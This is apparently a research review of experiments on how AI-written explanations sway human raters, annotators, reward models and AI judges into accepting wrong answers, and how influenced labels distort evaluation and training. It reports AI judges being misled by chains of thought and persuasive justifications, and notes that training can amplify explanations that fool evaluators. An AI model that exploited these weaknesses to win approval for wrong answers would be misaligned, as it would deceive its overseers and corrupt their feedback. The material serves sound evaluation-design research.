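Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided justification helpful 83% of the time and R1's own chain of thought helpful only 56.5% of the time, although a different model had written the justification and it could not describe R1's reasoning. A developer who chose a format by these ratings would pick the one-sided justification, which had the highest false approval rate.

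When people who saw the full chain of thought called it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This does not prove that helpful-sounding reasoning caused the errors, because people rated the explanation after judging the answer, and accepting an answer may have led them to rate its explanation more favorably.

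### Passages from the source

Explanations hurt people's ability to catch errors much more in an experiment where they could otherwise have read the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which about 30% were wrong. The researchers had instructed a language model to write plausible wrong answers.

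One third of the participants could read and search the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The rest saw an AI explanation of the answer and could not open the article.

Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and the overall share of answers that people accepted. The false approval rate, f, follows from these. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, then

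accuracy − acceptance = w(1 − 2f)

When people saw AI explanations, they were 80.8% accurate and accepted 86.5% of the model's answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, people accepted about 60% of the wrong ones. The last two columns of the table also assume that 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
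|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The explanation made people faster, but they missed more than half of the errors. The three groups' overall accuracy still did not differ significantly, because most of the answers were correct and people with explanations accepted almost all of those. If half of the answers had been wrong, the same approval rates would have given 82% accuracy with the whole article and 69% with the explanation.

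People did not seem to notice the difference, since their average confidence was 4.1 out of 5 with the article and 4.2 with either of the other formats. People given explanations rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people given the article. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

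The instructions may have added to the effect. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or incorrect, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants who expected a second opinion had good reason to take an endorsement seriously, so the 60% rate reflects trust in an apparently independent check as well as the persuasiveness of the text.

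The harm occurred mainly with answers that were lists or summaries, such as an article's main finding. For short facts, such as the location of a study, accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. People who saw retrieved paragraphs accepted too few answers (64.7%, when about 70% were correct). If the three paragraphs covered only part of a list, a careful reader might have rejected an answer that the rest of the article supported.

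### Explanations with the evidence at hand

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For every claim, they saw an AI's verdict, a percentage for its certainty and two evidence documents that they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. Instead of an explanation, the control group read a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

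| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explains the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explains the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one, such as the 4-point rise in the use of wrong verdicts when people read an explanation. Choosing to do more research is also a milder response than calling the verdict wrong, so these rates are not directly comparable with the false approval rates in the other experiments.

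People read less when they were given explanations. In the control group, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Reading less did not measurably increase errors, possibly because people checked selectively. Some participants said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. This correlation cannot establish the cause, but if trust leads people to skip the evidence, those most inclined to agree with the AI check its answers least carefully.

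The design encouraged people to use the evidence by putting it on the same screen. In early trials, people concentrated on the evidence so much that they ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added the time limit and asked participants whether to use the verdict, rather than asking whether the claim was true. They note that when other studies gave people links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% clicked them.

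Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. After the researchers removed the sources' names, some participants treated documents with numbers and statistics as more credible. The fabricated economic statistics that Wen and colleagues found could mislead people in the same way.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints this experiment as a thesis chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

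### More persuasive explanations

If persuasiveness itself misleads people, a more persuasive explanation should do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. The prediction came alone or with an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

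Accuracy did not change significantly as explanations became more persuasive, although the researchers had predicted it would fall. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but the increase was clear only for the neutral style. It was smaller and uncertain for the persuasive style, and the extreme style had even less effect, possibly because its exaggerated language put people off.

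If people rely more on an AI that is right 70% of the time, and the increase is equal for right and wrong predictions, their accuracy should rise by 0.4 points for every extra point of reliance. A gain that small would be hard to detect here. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. About 23% of people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw either persuasive style, compared with 30% when they saw the prediction alone, but this difference was not significant.

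Experienced evaluators seem to respond similarly. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. They worked without AI, with a recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the recommendation alone improved decisions. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong, without improving the outcome. Both accounts are second-hand, from the trade press and a company blog. The experiment also compared decisions with the judgment of four experts, which is less certain than the answer to an exam question.

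### When explanations help

Explanations can also improve people's judgment of AI answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and Bloch, 2026) compared several kinds of AI support on RAVEN puzzles, in which people complete a visual pattern, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. On the visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made people much more accurate, but adding explanations, heatmaps or the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the logic questions, explanations from a language model led to the highest accuracy and best helped people recover from the AI's errors.

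An abstract that appears to come from an earlier version attributes the contrast to "cognitive modality", meaning that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. The later text lists this as one of several possible reasons. Language models may also be better at one task than the other, and the explanations may have differed in quality.

Some people saw the AI's probabilities instead of an explanation, and these probabilities also differed between the tasks. On the logic questions, the AI often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. Explanations may have done better there partly because the probabilities were misleading. On the visual puzzles, the AI usually spread its probabilities over several answers, and people who saw them had the highest accuracy and caught the most errors, though not by a significant margin. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations generally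 help with verbal tasks.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, which explains many of these differences. Suppose a person earns 25 cents for catching an error and values their time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second. If they think there is a 20% chance that the answer is wrong, checking it is worth at most 5 cents, or 15 seconds of their time. They will skip a check that takes 30 seconds, but will do it if a retrieved passage shortens it to 10.

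An explanation can also make checking seem unnecessary. If a fluent argument convinces the same person that the chance of an error is only 5%, a check is worth less than 4 seconds of their time, so they will skip even the 10-second check. Whether an explanation reduces errors then depends on which is larger, the effort it saves in checking or the drop in the apparent need to check.

This account fits the contrast between the article and fact-checking experiments. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the explanation reduced the apparent need for a check, and people who saw it could not consult the article. In *Show me the evidence*, people could check with a click and some reading. Explanations reduced how much they read, but most still opened all the documents. The account also fits Marcoccia and colleagues' finding that people relied less on bad advice when errors cost them money. Deliberate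 choice cannot fully explain the results, though, because people with the AI still declined far fewer questions than people without it, even when wrong answers cost them money.

### What the reader knows

Readers who already know the answer to a problem can easily check a model's answer and gain little from an explanation. Before each problem in Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Those who said they knew the answer were most accurate, at 80%, when they saw no explanation. With the two-sided explanation, their accuracy was 61.5%, perhaps because the arguments against a correct answer made them doubt it.

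People who might have solved the problem with more time did best with the two-sided explanation. They judged 64% of the answers correctly with it, compared with 52% with the summary of the chain of thought and 47% with the answer alone. People who could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly with the answer alone and between 51% and 59% with an explanation. These comparisons are tentative because they split groups of 25 people into smaller ones and rely on people's own estimates of what they knew.

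The same explanation may help one reader and mislead another. Irons and colleagues recruited members of the public. They expect professional data curators to be less willing to accept an AI's explanation, because curators know how such texts are organised and care more about the result, but they did not test this. The MIT experiment is a reason for caution, because its experienced evaluators still followed the AI more often when it gave reasons.

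### Whether the explanation contains something to check

Explanations also differ in whether a careful reader can check them. An LSAT question states all its premises, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text of the question. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the table of facts did not settle whether a student would pass. The explanation could only interpret facts the participant already had, so the participant could not have verified its conclusion, even with more effort.

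Irons and colleagues relate their results to older research on automation. Systems that gather information often improve people's performance, but systems that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice errors. Similarly, people who read the AI explanation, which recommended a verdict, missed many more errors than people who read the retrieved paragraphs, which only supplied information.

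A two-sided explanation does not recommend a single verdict, and it gives the reader an objection to examine. But if the same model writes both sides, it may leave out an error it cannot detect. The reader also has to judge which argument is better, and a model may argue well for a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues therefore expect two-sided explanations to reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

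Si and colleagues found that people who saw both the model's explanation and the source passages did no better than people who saw only the passages.

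## Do AI explanations improve or distort the labels that raters produce?

When a rater misjudges an answer, the mistake becomes a label that a developer may use to train or score a model. The experiments with ordinary users suggest that raters who see explanations will make such mistakes. But a developer, unlike an ordinary user, can choose what each rater sees, collect several votes on each answer and leave the easy cases to an AI system. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried all three in a series of fact-checking experiments.

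### The task and the assistant

The raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from responses that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users. They were crowdworkers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Three people trained in fact-checking had also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

The assistant was a second language model, which the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotations from the results, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran this checker 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If 30 of 33 remaining runs gave the verdict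 "accurate", the confidence was 91%.

A rater saw only one of the runs that had reached the majority verdict. The researchers picked it using a reward model trained on people's preferences between fact-checks, so raters saw the version people were most likely to favour. The experiments did not measure whether this selection also made wrong verdicts more convincing.

The explanations therefore came from the checker, not from the model that wrote the sentence. A rater who trusted the checker too much could approve a false sentence that it had marked true or reject a true one that it had marked false. Jain and colleagues divide their results by whether the checker was right, not by whether the sentence was true, so the results measure overreliance on an assistant but not the false approval rate. The checker was also not fully independent of the model it checked, because the researchers built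 it from a later Gemini model.

### Leaving the easy cases to the checker

The checker alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help and 80.6% for majority votes among them. A developer who wanted only the more accurate labels would not have needed the raters.

On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and unaided majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the checker decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

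This arrangement is a hard test for explanations because raters get the checker's help only on a subset of sentences. The checker is wrong on about 40% of these, and unaided raters would do better on them than the checker does.

### Ten ways to rate a sentence

The researchers then divided their raters into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the checker's output, which had five components:

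- search results, with links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning the quotations the checker had selected from those results
- reasoning, which listed the claims in the sentence and explained how the evidence bore on each
- verdicts on the claims and on the whole sentence
- the confidence score, as a percentage and as "low", "medium" or "high"

One group saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included the reasoning, the verdicts or the confidence score. The last group saw two full fact-checks side by side, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was not.

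The table gives the share of correct labels on the 280 doubtful sentences for the displays that differed most.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
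| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Jain and colleagues report the unaided accuracy as 69.3% beside one of their charts and as 67.3% in their statistical analysis. The table uses 67.3% because it is consistent with their separate results for the sentences that the checker got right and wrong. They do not report the 45%, but it can be calculated from the other two numbers in its row.

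Of the displays tested, only the search results and evidence significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the checker was right and did not measurably reduce it when the checker was wrong. The checker may quote useful evidence even when its verdict is wrong, and a rater who sees only the quotations can reach a different conclusion.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the checker was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the explanations made little difference.

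It is less clear which component did the harm. Raters were less accurate on sentences the checker got wrong when they saw its reasoning without verdicts or its overall verdict alone, but neither drop was statistically significant. Seeing a verdict with a confidence score lowered their accuracy on these sentences significantly. The score was never above about 62% on them, so low scores did not make raters cautious enough.

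The opposing fact-checks had no significant effect, good or bad. They contained twice as much text as any other display, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored them. The checker had also never been trained to argue both sides. This result is a reason not to rely on the more favourable findings for two-sided explanations, which came from students and ordinary users.

Neither warnings nor bonus pay prevented the overreliance. Raters saw warnings in several places on the display that its contents could be misleading. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right. This bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the checker got wrong from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. By contrast,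 higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

### The best display depends on the checker

The full explanation does better against the evidence alone when the checker is right more often. If the effects in the table held at every level of checker accuracy, the evidence alone would produce better labels when the checker was right less than about 74% of the time, and the display with reasoning and verdicts would produce better labels above that. The exact figures would change with easier sentences, but the researchers found that some other displays beat the evidence alone where the checker was more confident.

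A developer might choose the full explanation because it gives the highest average accuracy across all the sentences. Raters would then agree with the checker on most sentences and miss more than half of its mistakes. They would still be less accurate than the checker alone, so the developer would be paying for a human check that mostly repeats the checker's verdicts.

### Combining several votes

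In a follow-up, 264 raters worked with the search results and evidence, and the researchers collected enough ratings to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining them with the checker's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided and 87.7% for the checker alone.

The two-point gain probably overstates what the evidence contributed. The unaided votes came from the first wave of the study, while raters in the follow-up could have taken part before and had time to improve. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on. About three quarters of the remaining errors were sentences on which the checker was confidently wrong, and no rater saw those sentences under this arrangement.

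Majority votes help only if raters do not share the same mistakes. Suppose five people judge each sentence independently and all sentences are equally hard. On the sentences that the checker gets wrong, unaided raters are each right 61.5% of the time, so a majority of five would be right about 71% of the time. Raters who see the reasoning and verdicts are each right about 45% of the time, so a majority of five would be right only 41% of the time. Once an explanation misleads more than half of the raters, adding raters makes the majority label less likely to be correct.

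### When raters gain experience

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave with the same pool of raters, who now had more practice at fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. They ran four conditions at the same time, with about 471 people in each: no help, search results with evidence, the full fact-check with its confidence score, and the full fact-check without the score.

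On the 280 doubtful sentences, the evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The full fact-check, which included evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence scores, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

This wave gives a fairer comparison for the combined method, because the aided and unaided raters had similar experience. The combination reached 90.3% with majority votes from unaided raters on the doubtful sentences, and 90.5% when raters saw evidence. The evidence therefore added little to the gain over the checker alone, which came almost entirely from giving the doubtful sentences to people.

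A developer who tests an assistant only once may keep using it after it has stopped helping. Deferring to the checker does more harm when the rater could have contributed more independently.

### Labels that a model suggests

Raters can shift towards a model's labels even when those labels come without explanations. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, workers chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism".

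Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen for the excerpt. These labels appeared in a list of "suggested tags", in a list that named AI as the source, or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on the format. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 28–38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. The suggestions influenced workers even when they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

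Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same test, and neither model changed between the two scorings.

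In the simplest form of the evaluation loop, a model proposes labels, people approve most of them, and the developer scores the model against the approved labels. The score rises because the model's suggestions have shifted those labels towards its own answers. Schroeder and colleagues note that evaluating a model with labels it has influenced goes against accepted practice, but they expect it to become more common as more systems add people to review AI output.

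The shift can also change what researchers conclude from the data. By majority vote, unaided raters found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. Raters who had seen GPT-4's list found 19, so one of the rarest motives became one of the most common in its category.

However, these labels are matters of interpretation, and even the unaided workers often disagreed. There was no gold label, so the experiment can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The suggestions may have helped some workers notice a suitable label they had overlooked among the 20. Workers with suggestions felt more confident about the task in most conditions, but they were no faster.

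### Are the influenced labels worse?

Psychologists call this kind of shift anchoring. People who see a value before they judge tend to stay close to it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of anchoring on both scores and quality. The study looked at parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Researchers often built the standards for testing parsers by asking people to correct a parser's output, because this was faster than labelling from scratch.

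For 360 sentences, one person labelled the grammar from scratch and a second person corrected the result. Two other people separately corrected the outputs of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three resulting sets of labels. The scores in the table are the percentage of words that a parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

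| Standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels made from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels that people made from scratch. When people instead made the labels by correcting one parser's output, that parser scored higher than the other, so comparing a model with a competitor does not remove the bias. Each parser also scored higher against corrections of the other's output than against the labels made from scratch, because the two parsers shared some of their choices. Using a different model to suggest the labels therefore removes only part of the bias.

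A fifth person, who did not know where the labels had come from, judged the disagreements. When the labels differed on which word another word depends on, judges preferred the ones made from scratch over the corrected Turbo output 64% of the time and over the corrected RBG output 61% of the time. This preference was about 78% when a corrector had approved a choice that only one parser made, and 58% when both parsers had made the same choice.

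The anchoring occurred even though the annotators were experienced and the form prompted them to pay attention. They were five students with two months of training and five months of annotation work behind them, and they had to mark each word explicitly if they approved all of its labels.

### Why developers keep showing the suggestions

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a language model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When the labels were hidden, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the labels were shown again for the next 160 texts. High agreement was a weak reason to show them, since both people may have followed the model.

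The effort of making a correction matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people tables from company reports, along with suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions supposedly taken from those tables. People who had to supply the right value when they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

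Rating forms can create the same imbalance. If a rater must explain a rejection but can approve with one click, approving takes less effort regardless of the answer's quality. In signal detection terms, this shifts the rater's criterion towards "correct". A persuasive explanation would then add to an existing bias towards approval.

Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. They surveyed participants' attitudes a week before the task to avoid influencing their work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. Who is on a rating team can therefore affect how much a model influences its own labels.

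### Retraining on the influenced labels

Unlike Jain and colleagues, Schroeder and colleagues, and Berzak and colleagues, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) retrained a model on the labels that their participants produced. Their paper, *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied active learning, in which a model selects the examples it is least sure about for a person to label. They proposed that the model should also show the person its prediction and its reasons.

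Three groups of 12 participants saw census profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The first group saw only the profiles, the second also saw the model's predictions, and the third saw the profiles and predictions with a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced each prediction. The model was a simple statistical classifier that started with two labelled examples and retrained after every new label.

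| What participants saw | Labels that matched the model's prediction | Correct labels | Model's accuracy after 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 55.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

The model learned about equally well in all three groups, with no statistically significant differences in accuracy. But each group supplied only 240 labels at this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed an accuracy loss of a few percentage points. Participants also labelled examples for a more mature model, which had already learned from 200 correct labels. Adding 20 more labels changed that model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points in any group.

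Explanations had opposite effects on different participants, which the averages did not show. Compared with seeing only the model's prediction, also seeing its explanation led participants who had done well in practice trials to give better labels. It led those who had done badly to give worse labels and to agree with the model more often when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help the less knowledgeable participants most.

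These explanations contained no rhetoric, and the chart was faithful because it came directly from the classifier's weights. The chart could still mislead people who knew too little about the task to criticize it.

Explanations also helped people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. Those who saw explanations trusted the early, inaccurate model less and the mature one more, while those who saw only predictions did not. A rater may therefore judge the model as a whole more accurately and still accept too many of its individual mistakes.

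The experiment showed people explanations, collected their labels and trained a new model on those labels, but it did not use RLHF. The labels served as correct answers for the classifier to learn, not as rewards for winning approval. A formula produced the chart, so the classifier could not learn a more convincing style. Anchoring could still have slowed its learning, because a person who always agreed with the model would have given it back its own predictions as training data.

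### Feedback on the model's reasons

Some developers ask people to comment on a model's reasons as well as its answers, hoping to correct the reasoning directly. In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) asked people for feedback on an AI's image classifications and showed a randomly assigned group the AI's explanations as well. The explanations made people more engaged, but also made their feedback more similar to the AI's own reasoning.

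The resemblance is not necessarily a fault, since the AI's reasons may be good. But a developer who treats such feedback as independent human reasoning may be training the model partly on its own ideas. Buck and colleagues don't report results from a model trained on this feedback, so how much the resemblance would affect a model remains open.

Comments from the income experiment show that an explanation can both enrich and limit feedback. Participants who saw only the model's prediction wrote mostly about the person's occupation. Those who saw the chart discussed a wider range of features, and 81 of their comments proposed changing a feature's weight. But Ghai and colleagues found only one participant who suggested adding a feature that the chart did not show.

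## Are AI judges and reward models swayed by explanations too?

Human raters judge only a sample of a model's answers, but a reward model scores every answer the model produces during training. Even a small project needs many scores. To prepare training data for *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 3,000 algebra problems and ranked them with a reward model, which required 30,000 scores.

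Training uses so many scores that even an evaluator's rare mistakes can affect it. Suppose that an explanation for a wrong answer has a 5% chance of fooling either a person or an AI judge. A person who reads one explanation faces only that 5% risk. If a model writes 16 explanations for the judge, and the chances are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one fools it. Training then makes explanations like the successful one more common.

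### Varying only the explanation

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers vary it while keeping the question, the answer and any evidence the same. Human studies usually need separate groups of people, because someone will remember an answer they have already judged. An AI judge starts each judgment afresh, so researchers can give it the same answer with and without an explanation.

The test needs both correct and wrong answers so that researchers can distinguish a change in the judge's criterion from a change in its sensitivity.

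Cai and colleagues added two controls to their test of 14 judges on questions about images. One was an empty explanation, generic text that sounded like a justification but contained nothing specific to the question. The other was a mismatched explanation, taken from a different question in the same subject area. If judges reacted only to the presence of extra text, these controls should have had the same effect as real explanations.

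Judges became more lenient only when the explanation supported the particular answer they were judging. Empty explanations made them slightly stricter. Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges stricter, raising the average share of correct answers they rejected to 54%, from 23% with no explanation.

### Judging answers about images

In tests by Cai and colleagues, the short justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, chains of thought by 13.8, and deliberately persuasive arguments by 12.5. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, from threats to dense information. Three AI models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how rhetorical each technique's arguments were, and these ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted. A model therefore does not need to learn rhetoric to gain approval from such judges, since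 an ordinary explanation works as well.

A judge accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers it had previously called "definitely incorrect" once it saw a plausible explanation for them. With an empty explanation, it accepted only 10%, so random variation between runs accounts for at most a small part of the change.

The judges answered only 52% of these questions correctly on their own, so the researchers built a second set of 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and attached an intentionally wrong answer to each. Because the judges usually knew the right answer, they were much harder to fool, but they still accepted 16% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 23% with a persuasive one.

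The judges also differed widely in how explanations affected them. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 20 points among the eight open-source judges. Among the six proprietary ones, four became more lenient by 4 to 13 points and two became stricter. One of the two, GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones when it read short justifications. But on a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, it accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

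Two variations made the effect stronger. On the separate set, the researchers drew a red box around the object the answer named, even if it was the wrong one. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 27% with no explanation to 42.5% with a justification, and to about 50% with the justification and the box. In another test, they merged the answer and explanation into one response, as chatbots usually do. The explanation then raised ratings of wrong answers by 0.20–0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate. The main experiment may therefore understate the effect on ordinary responses.

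Telling judges to be conservative helped only some of them. With persuasive explanations, the instruction raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another's by 1 point.

### Reading the model's reasoning

The judges of images could look at the image, but a judge of a factual answer without a source has only its own knowledge and what the answering model wrote. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested ten judges on factual and mathematical questions. Each judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with its chain of thought.

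The table covers questions from Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions. Tu and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all answers, so these approval rates come from dividing their figures by the share of answers that were wrong or correct. Each cell gives the rate for the answer alone, then for the answer with its reasoning.

| Model that answered | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
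|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

Reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small model, misled Qwen3-8B itself when it acted as a judge, but not the two stronger judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to catch most of the wrong answers, though it also rejected many more of the correct ones. Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, misled every judge tested on it. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when the answer was wrong.

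These judges became more lenient and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4o judged DeepSeek's answers, its sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.5 to 0.7, because it accepted nearly all of the answers, right or wrong. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, average sensitivity did not clearly change. The difference may be because judges of factual questions could check the reasoning only against memory. This is worrying for training, since a model's explanations are likely to improve as the model does.

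The prompt may exaggerate the size of the effect. Judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and "uncertain" counted as a rejection. A judge that already thought an answer was probably right could therefore switch from rejecting it to accepting it just by becoming more confident. The judges also had to reply without reasoning first.

Seeing the reasoning behind answers can raise a judge's overall accuracy while also making it accept more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to a set of simple arithmetic problems, 94% of which were correct. Its verdicts were right 75% of the time without the reasoning and 95% of the time with it, but it accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it. On a harder set with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, another small judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 24 of the wrong answers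 without the reasoning and 61 with it.

To test what the judges responded to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as a statement about the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. The added sentences gave no reason to doubt the answers, so GPT-4o was judging both whether the answer was right and how coherent the text was. When the researchers put the same sentences at the end, its acceptance rate fell only to 39.2%.

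Reasoning can influence judges of actions as well as answers. Rewording an AI agent's reasoning has raised its judged success above its true success.

### Finding flaws in the reasoning

A judge that can find the flaw in an argument has some protection against it. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether three AI judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, could find flaws in mathematical reasoning. Mittal and Arike took 450 solutions in which human labellers had approved every step, and replaced one step in the middle of each with a plausible one that did not follow logically.

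When a judge saw the solution only up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed, it caught the error 83–95% of the time. It also objected to 10–30% of the original, correct steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors and raised the most false alarms, so it caught more errors partly because it objected more often.

Judges did worse with whole solutions. When asked to locate an inconsistency, they reported one in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the sound ones. They named the exact step in only 56–68% of the altered solutions. The errors o4-mini missed in the single-step test tended to be in steps with less mathematical notation. If this holds more widely, judges will find it harder to catch flaws in explanations written in ordinary prose.

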